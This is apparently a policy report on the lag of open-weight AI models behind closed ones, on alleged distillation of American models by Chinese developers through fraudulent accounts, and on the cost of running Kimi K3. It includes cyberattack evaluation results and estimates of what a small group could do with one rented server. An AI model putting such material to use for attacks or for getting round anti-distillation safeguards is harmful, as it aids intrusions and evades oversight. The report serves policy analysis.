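Most studies measure how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open-weight model is now. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score. It found an average lag of about three and a half months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over that period. Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a while, whereas open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

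CAISI got a figure twice as high for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields and judged it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260, which means its odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

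Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did better than V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with a closed model from six months earlier. Some of that improvement may be due to a change of tests. V4 Pro had done badly on abstract-reasoning puzzles, which weren't among the tests listed for GLM-5.2. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored no better than V4 Pro (42 per cent against 44).

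Britain's AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models lag closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not a leader at hacking even when it was new.

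Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. It uses a separate index of hacking ability that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available | General | 3.5 |
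| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months for Moonshot's Kimi K3. In the simulated network attack, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 was clearly better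 at hacking than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models, but its overall score is uncertain because it depended on the Chrome test alone.

Cloutier and colleagues instead measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new generation. They found 8.5 months for models that reason step by step and about five or six months for the software agents that came next, and concluded that the time halves with each generation. Three generations are little evidence for that conclusion, and the result depends on which model one chooses as the first. But recent releases have caught up quickly by some measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

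### Why the figures disagree

The measured lag can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, estimated that the same model was eight months behind. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on three public maths tests. The gap was much wider on two tests that are not public, where V4 Pro scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78 in programming and 46 against 79 on abstract puzzles.

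A comparison across 17 benchmarks found the same pattern, with open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models may train more aggressively than others on public test problems or close imitations of them. Private tests may also understate what open-weight models can do, because testers often keep the problems private by running the model through an outside hosting company, which may set it up badly. That can't account for CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

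The studies also differ in what they count as catching up. Epoch AI uses a lenient test. It resamples its benchmark data many times and counts the open-weight model as level if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the estimated lag rises from four months to six. A cruder calculation gives about seven months, since the average gap was 8 index points and Epoch AI has found that the leading score rises by 14 points a year.

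All these lags are measured from the date a closed model became available for testing, but companies often finish a model months before releasing it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days for a recent Anthropic model. Chinese developers also take some time to publish a model after training it, but if they take less, the American lead is larger among all existing models than among released ones. Unreleased models matter most to a government concerned about secret weapons research or AI that speeds up AI research. Hackers and their victims are mostly affected by the models available to use.

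### How much of the lag is due to the controls?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-5, nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, but it calls this estimate speculative. If the leading developers were using at least that many in April 2026, and their methods were as efficient as DeepSeek's, the formula gives a lag of at least ten months at tenfold annual growth. Most of the measured lags are much shorter.

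V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5 eight months later with a seventh of the operations. Better methods alone probably can't explain this, since they would have had to cut the computing needed about fifteenfold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for image recognition in the earlier estimate. DeepSeek's engineers may be unusually good at saving computing power because they have had to be. They can also learn from the leaders' published research, and some developers may train on answers from the leaders' models. The estimate of GPT-5's operations may be too high. V4 Pro may also be less capable than even CAISI's tests suggest, which would make the true lag longer.

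These explanations have different implications for policy. If Chinese developers are more efficient, tighter chip controls will still slow them, but they will start from a stronger position. If they depend on American models, the United States could lengthen the lag by cutting off access to those models, without changing its chip controls. And if the tests overstate what Chinese models can do, the controls may already be working better than they appear to.

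Nobody can observe how long the lag would have been without the controls, so they may have lengthened even a short one. If they halved Chinese developers' effective compute, they added about three and a half months in the illustration, and an eight-month lag would have been about four and a half months without them. Some of the lag would exist anyway. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Amazon needs no export licence to buy chips for its American data centres.

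Changes in the lag over time don't show whether the controls are working either. Epoch AI's average rose slightly between its two studies, but the new figure is within the old one's margin of error, and AISI's average fell. If the controls were leaving Chinese developers increasingly short of chips, one might expect the lag to lengthen, but faster progress at the frontier could cancel that out.

A lag of even a few months can be useful to people who are prepared to use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that an open-weight model could now build such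 attacks too. Anthropic has an interest in making its own caution look wise and a free competitor look dangerous, but there is other evidence that GLM-5.3 is capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The lag between closed and open models makes little difference to users who are still waiting for such a fix.

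## Kimi K3 and training on a stronger model's answers

Training on answers from American models may let some Chinese developers keep up while using fewer chips. Controls on chips don't cover this, because someone in Shanghai who gets an answer from Anthropic's Claude receives only text. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly this way.

### Three ways to learn from a stronger model

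In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the one they are training the student. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it knows. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce those probabilities. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the student gives it *q<sub>i</sub>*, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

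−Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *q<sub>i</sub>*,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the teacher gives word A a probability of 90 per cent, B 8 per cent and C 2 per cent. A student that matches it exactly scores 0.38. A student that gives A 90 per cent but swaps B and C scores a worse 0.46, so training corrects it. With an ordinary sentence containing A, both students would score the same, because only A's probability would count. The student needs fewer examples when it trains on the teacher's probabilities, because they also carry information about words other than A.

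This method requires the teacher's probabilities and is easiest when both models split text into the same tokens. It suits a developer that is shrinking its own model or learning from an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) describes this method when explaining the charge against Moonshot, but customers of a closed model generally get its text without the full probabilities.

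They can still train a student to predict that text like any other document, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. This requires only a large collection of requests and replies, and it transfers working habits well, such as how to set out a proof or when to run a test. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is especially useful. Anthropic measured this with Claude Opus 4.8, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026). A student trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent, or 43 fewer tasks. The comparison doesn't show how many tasks the student could have solved without training on Claude's output.

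Written answers are worse at teaching a model to recover from its own mistakes. A student model that picks the same next step as its teacher 99 times out of 100 will follow the teacher through a whole 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. After it picks a different step, it may face situations that the teacher's answers never covered.

Using the teacher as a grader helps with this. The student tries each problem several times, the teacher scores the attempts against a list of criteria, and training makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. This form of reinforcement learning is useful for work that no program can check, and the student may surpass the teacher, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But the student has to succeed sometimes. In 16 attempts, a student that solves a problem one time in ten will succeed at least once about 81 per cent of the time,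 compared with less than 2 per cent for a student that solves it one time in a thousand. The developer also needs its own chips to produce the attempts.

How much a student model learns from a stronger model's answers therefore depends on how good it already is. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, then solved 29 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school maths competition, while one with 32 billion weights solved 73 per cent. When DeepSeek instead trained the larger model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved only 47 per cent.

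Training that base model takes most of the computing. Twenty million answers of 10,000 tokens each would total 200 billion tokens, about 1.4 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. The chips that trained V3 in 57 days could process those tokens once in less than a day. Distillation can spare a developer many of the experiments, failed attempts and expert hours needed to produce equally good examples, but the developer still has to go through the long first stage of training.

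CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) links the practice to China's shortage of computing power under export controls. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that people wrongly take Chinese developers' rapid progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Developers do need those chips to train on the answers, but not to collect them, since Anthropic's own chips do most of the computing for that step.

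### The disclosures of February 2026 and the April memo

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and a reply. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the alleged use broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. It said technical records pointed to each company and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. According to Anthropic, Moonshot mainly sought help with programming, data analysis, images and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek, which had the fewest exchanges, used Claude partly as a grader.

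OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security. Google reported one case in which its Gemini model received 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

The numbers were much higher in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company, where it gave a figure.

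| Developer | Reported in February | Reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

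These figures measure traffic, and only some of it can have become training data. Over one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot also passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the replies as Kimi's, and kept at least some of them for training. If so, Claude answered requests that would otherwise have needed Moonshot's own chips. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders can't inspect its records, but its claims are specific enough for the companies to dispute if they are wrong.

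The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memo to federal agencies. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios thought the copies lacked the full capabilities of the originals but sold for less. He promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate, and the administration was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International. A Lawfare article doubted that this would frighten anyone in China.

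### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, was one of the largest open-weight models ever, and that developers in a blind test preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites. It compared less well with the best American models at hacking.

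Five days after the release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers who had built their models on theft. He said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, to develop K3.

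Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted by Asia Times. Moonshot would have needed a licence to acquire the servers, even outside China, but renting the chips in Thailand may well have been legal before the November rule on remote access.

Moonshot did not comment on the allegations, but the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce said they lacked "any actual evidence" and accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly to be copies. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of the ministry's statement, remarks that the ministry denied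 the practice while defending it as widespread in both countries.

Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the AI company Snorkel AI, had made a similar argument about Fable. He said that Moonshot could not have collected that much data, trained a model and released it in two weeks, and Fable had been public only since 1 July. That rules out Fable as the main source of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could still have added Fable's answers late in training. If V3's chips could process 200 billion tokens in less than a day, training a much larger model like K3 on that many tokens might take several days, plus the time needed to collect and check the data.

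In a September advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Developers usually do both after the long first stage of training, so the allegation is compatible with Fable's data having been added late in training. The agencies linked 18 American models, including Fable, to K3 and its predecessor K2, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

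Anthropic's own September report does not repeat the accusation about Fable. It ties Moonshot to the Opus models and names Fable in only one case, in which Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up. Anthropic is well placed to know who used Fable, so the omission weakens the government's claim. It doesn't disprove the claim, because the government may have other sources and Anthropic can report only what it has detected. Eight outside researchers have also suggested that Moonshot and Z.ai may have trained on hidden reasoning from American models, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*. The public evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers is fairly strong, but the evidence about Fable is much weaker, and nobody has shown how much of K3's ability came from any American model.

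The agencies think distillation contributed a lot, and describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees. He thinks distillation has mattered less as Chinese models have approached the best American ones and developers have relied more on reinforcement learning. If distillation were enough, he argues, anyone could catch up with K3 or Z.ai's GLM models by training on their answers, and nobody has. Fedasiuk adds that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own way of making many software agents work together. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. That fits DeepSeek's experiment, in which good examples helped a capable model a great deal but did not remove the need for one.

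In the advisory, the agencies said that DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. If DeepSeek saved on research by using American models, a company without access to them would have to spend more. The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

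### Safeguards and identity checks

American developers can act against distillation without a new law. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, which was less useful to the student model in Anthropic's experiment than the full reasoning. Its newer models restrict how a customer's program may edit earlier parts of a conversation. Automatic filters block suspicious requests, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

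The benefit to distillers may not have fallen by as much. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning, as 许 explains, and a distiller can still learn from answers and summaries. The figure also leaves out any distillation Anthropic hasn't detected.

Defenses against distillation also affect honest customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide to the editing restriction, warns developers that they may have to change programs that shorten long conversations or switch tools partway through. Anthropic says its filter wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand. At that rate, a service screening 100 million requests a day could wrongly flag up to 100,000. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for requests that the filter blocks. The three agencies suggest that developers go further and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The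 Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way to know it.

More simply, Anthropic can require users with suspicious-looking accounts to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. It has also tightened checks in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. Such checks should make false accounts more expensive, but they can't stop a genuine customer from passing answers on. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors.

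A distiller can also go to a developer with weaker defences. Z.ai's staff did this when they gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and a less careful competitor could have taken that money. Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud companies to adopt the same defences, but each has a financial reason to leave the problem to others.

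### Sanctions and the problem of definition

The Trump administration wants to punish large-scale copying without discouraging ordinary distillation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, officials treat small or authorised distillation as normal, but call it theft when a company does it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts or in breach of an American developer's terms.

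It's hard to write that distinction into law. Fedasiuk points out that every AI developer uses distillation and that any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so a ban would be unenforceable. A bank that saves Claude's replies to its customers and later trains a cheaper model on them uses the same technique as Moonshot. The number of queries doesn't separate the cases neatly, since the reported campaigns range from 100,000 queries to 151 million exchanges. The word "theft" is also awkward for American developers, because artists, authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

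Fedasiuk would therefore punish the fraud rather than the training. Opening accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards is wrong whatever the culprit does with the answers, and he thinks existing law is enough to act against it. His approach seems the most workable, though it would not cover a company that buys the same answers from a third party.

Bessent said in July that the government could sanction companies that engaged in covert distillation on an industrial scale, or add them to the Entity List. By mid-October it had listed no Chinese developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). David Sacks had suggested that government action might be less urgent if companies defended their models better against distillation.

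Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might add little to existing controls. Moonshot already needs a licence for advanced chips, and Anthropic refuses to serve it. Axios reports that a listing would effectively stop Americans from using a developer's models without a licence. Formally, though, the list restricts what others send to a company, not what they download from it, such as K3. American businesses might still avoid a listed developer for fear of breaking the law. That would reduce Moonshot's income, but Moonshot would keep anything it had already learned from Claude.

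Two bills in Congress would restrict American customers of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon ban models from ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, and any model "substantially derived" from theirs, including by distillation. A contractor would then have to know which models' answers its supplier had trained on, which may be impossible if Chinese models wrote part of the text that developers collect from the internet. Neither bill had become law by mid-October. The bills could make distillation less profitable by shrinking the market for the resulting models, but they wouldn't stop developers from distilling Claude.

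### The delays that Reuters reported

The best evidence that the defences are working comes from a Reuters report of 26 November 2026, based on people familiar with the two companies' plans. According to the version in The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of two people who described the delay attributed it partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new American rule on remote access to chips could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

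Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets this model perform as well as models with two to three trillion weights. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion.

A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become harder to copy, so Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest ones. Moonshot trains its models on computing power rented abroad. It expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between major releases to a year, which would put Kimi K4's release around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has some protection because it has its own data centre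 with Chinese chips.

The account comes from anonymous sources, who can reveal plans that a company would never announce. Outsiders can confirm that GLM-5.5 had not appeared by the time of the report, but they can't check that November was the original date. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

The sources are less reliable on what caused the delay. Only one person linked it to distillation safeguards, and that person said they were only part of the reason. An employee may know that the company got less data from Claude than it wanted without knowing how much sooner the model would have been ready with more. Blaming American restrictions is also more comfortable than blaming one's own engineers. Finally, GLM-5.5 has four times as many weights as the model behind GLM-5.4, which could have delayed it by itself.

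Still, the report describes two effects that American officials wanted. Safeguards on models had apparently slowed both companies before the rule on remote access took effect, and both expected that rule to slow them further. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta also suggests that it still found answers from American models useful after releasing K3. The forecasts about chips are harder to test. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release K4 in January 2027, but the rule's grace period for existing customers lasts until 17 February, so releasing K4 on time would be poor evidence that Moonshot can do without the chips.

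## Running published weights: the computing power a download does not supply

Moonshot needs chips to serve its models as well as to train them, and it ran short soon after releasing Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, it temporarily stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand had exceeded its expectations, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects the suspension to China's wider trouble getting AI chips. That is plausible, though a company with plenty of chips can also underestimate demand.

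A week later Moonshot published K3's weights, and other companies began serving the model on their own chips the same day. One of them, Umans, had no advance notice and no agreement with Moonshot. *Kimi K3 from day zero* explains that Umans needed only the public download and free software. Larger hosts often share their revenue with a model's developer in return for early access. Publishing the weights may have eased Moonshot's shortage, because companies abroad supplied chips that Moonshot could not have imported, and some may also have paid Moonshot.

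### From 2.8 trillion weights to a server

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot trained it to work with most of them stored as four-bit numbers. There are eight bits in a byte, so at four bits each the weights fill

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. Umans found that the actual file is about 1.56 terabytes. The format adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision.

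Like DeepSeek's V3, K3 uses only some of its weights for each token. According to Moonshot's description of the model in Dell's *Kimi K3*, it uses 104 billion, including those in 16 of its 896 specialised parts, or experts. This reduces the calculation required, but the whole file still has to stay in the chips' memory because the next token may need any of the other experts.

AI servers usually hold eight chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a free program for running models, reports that K3 "can barely fit" in one server with Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200 chips for one copy of the model. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a rival program, also uses 32 H200s for heavy traffic. The table combines these figures with rental prices for 28 November 2026 from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price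 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Fewest chips that hold the file | Chips in the set-up above | Rent per chip-hour | Rent per hour for the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 | 12 | 32 | $6.88 | $220 |
| B200 | 192 | 9 | 16 | $9.52 | $152 |
| B300 | 288 | 6 | 8 | $10.85 | $87 |

The set-ups have more chips than the file needs because a server must also hold the text it is processing in memory. The H200, the best Nvidia chip that qualifies for the easier licensing terms of January 2026, is the most expensive way to run K3.

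The rents are uncertain. EconoTimes does not name the index behind them, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, which uses tests from August, assumes only $2.26 to $3.00 per chip-hour, or $18 to $24 an hour for a B300 server. Even at $87 an hour, or about $2,100 a day, a small company or a successful criminal gang could afford to rent one.

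### What one server can do

Umans tested a single B300 server with requests that each contained 8,192 tokens of new text and required a 1,000-token answer. The server handled 16 requests at once and generated about 38 tokens a second for each. Its total output was 552 tokens a second, including the time spent processing the input.

At that rate it could write nearly 48,000 such answers a day, enough for about 2,400 people to ask 20 questions each if the questions were spread evenly over the day and night. Each answer would cost about 4.4 cents at the November rent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists prices of $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. At those prices, the same request costs 4.0 cents. So a group that kept its own server busy would pay about as much as Moonshot's customers do, and Moonshot could neither see the group's requests nor cut it off.

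The number of software agents the server could run is harder to estimate. An agent that never pauses takes up one of the 16 places, so the server could run 16 such agents at a cost of about $5.40 an hour each. But SemiAnalysis processed far more tokens on the same kind of chip when it tested K3 on agents that write software. Each chip processed 6,083 tokens a second, including both those the model read and those it wrote, while giving every user 50 tokens a second. At that rate, a server of eight chips would process about 48,700 tokens a second, while Umans' server processed about 5,100, counted the same way.

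Much of the difference probably arises because agents keep going back to the same files. A server can store its earlier work on a file instead of redoing it, but Umans deliberately emptied that store before each round of tests. If the whole difference carried over to the number of agents, one server could run about 150, at less than 60 cents an hour each. However, Umans' first set-up, with two B200 servers, could safely run only two agents at a time. The range of 16 to 150 agents is therefore rough and depends heavily on the operator's skill.

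### Limiting volume and limiting access

Suppose a government wants ten million K3 agents to work around the clock. It needs 5 million B300s at 16 agents per server, or about 530,000 at 150 per server. A B300 does roughly as much 8-bit calculation as two and a half H100s, so the government needs the equivalent of 1.3 million to 12.5 million H100s. ChinaTalk's central estimate of the computing power Chinese companies have, at home and abroad, was 2.8 million H100-equivalents. China would need about half of that total at 150 agents per server, and more than four times that total at 16.

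Most of China's chips are also much worse than B300s at this kind of work. vLLM (2026) found that a GB300, a close relative of the B300, served a DeepSeek model 20.8 times as fast as an H200, although its peak calculating speed is only about 7.5 times as high. vLLM was promoting its support for the new chip, and the H200 might have done better in a different set-up. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* finds a fivefold difference even among recent chips, with the GB300 first and AMD's MI355X last. Totals in H100-equivalents may therefore overstate how many agents China could run, and selling China H200s but nothing newer may limit its inference more than the chips' TPP suggests.

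Chip controls can thus limit how much a state or a large company does with a published model, but they do very little to stop a small group from using it at all. Such a group needs eight chips, and data centres around the world contain millions. Even a Chinese customer could rent that many without triggering the licence requirement in the November 2026 rule, which has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The B300 can do about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, so the threshold equals 200 B300s, or 25 servers. If BIS set the threshold low enough to cover a single server, data centres would have to investigate almost all their customers.

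Hacking is one example of what a small group might do with a single server. In the British and American test described earlier, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and a server that runs 16 agents could make them in two batches. But ten attempts are too few to establish the true rate, which could be below 1 per cent or above 40. In a real network, failed attempts might also alert the defenders. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the strongest closed models completed the attack six or seven times in ten with their safeguards switched off, so a gang with one of those would need only two or three attempts for a similar chance of success. However, the developers of closed models can ban a customer who tries this, while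 nobody can take K3 away from someone who has downloaded it.

Some things a state might want to do with AI also need little computing power. To read a billion private messages a day, at 200 tokens each, K3 would have to process about 2.3 million tokens a second. That would take about 3,650 B300s at the rate Umans measured, or about 380 at the rate SemiAnalysis measured. China could easily manage this even with worse chips, and a much smaller model would probably be good enough. Limits on volume are better suited to preventing work that keeps growing, such as that of a huge workforce of AI software engineers or hackers.

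### Why inference matters more than it did

A limit on volume would have mattered less when models were mainly used to give short answers. Developers have since found that models do better when they compute for longer. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported an experiment with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, on a difficult American school maths competition. With one attempt per problem, the model got 71 per cent right. When DeepSeek had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, it got 86.7 per cent right. Using 64 times the computing added about 16 percentage points, an average of 2.6 points for each doubling. That gain is too small to justify the extra computing for homework, but it may be worthwhile for a weapons designer or a drug company with one important problem to solve.

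Agents use far more computing power. Moonshot says that K3 worked by itself for 48 hours to design a small chip and test it in simulation. At 38 tokens a second, that would occupy one of the places on Umans' server for as long as 6,500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would. For an analysis of gravitational waves, K3 ran more than 20 agents at once, so one user's project could fill the server. Moonshot chose these examples to show off K3, and most requests are surely much smaller, but they show how quickly a few demanding users can exhaust a supply of chips.

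Inference has also become a large part of training. Reinforcement learning uses it to generate the model's many attempts at each problem, and developers also have models write synthetic data, such as worked solutions, for other models to learn from. Producing a token takes about two operations for each weight in use, while training on a token takes about six. If a model writes ten tokens for every one the developer trains on, inference takes about 20 operations per weight and training about six, so inference uses more than three quarters of the computing. A shortage of chips for running models can therefore also delay the next model.

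Nvidia's H20 suits this kind of work, and Moonshot evidently has access to some, since it used them for several of K3's benchmark tests. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run fast on a particular chip. A developer with more chips could give its engineers more of this help, so its advantage in inference might lead to an advantage in research.

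### Smaller models on modest hardware

One objection to these calculations, which are all for K3, is that a much smaller model will soon do the same work. Recent open-weight models give some idea of how soon. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published in April 2026, has about 1.6 trillion weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June, has about 750 billion and did better than V4 Pro in CAISI's tests. In November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduced a model with 375 billion weights that ranked first or second among the open-weight models compared on most tests of programming and agents. The memory needed for roughly this level of ability had fallen by a factor of about four in seven months.

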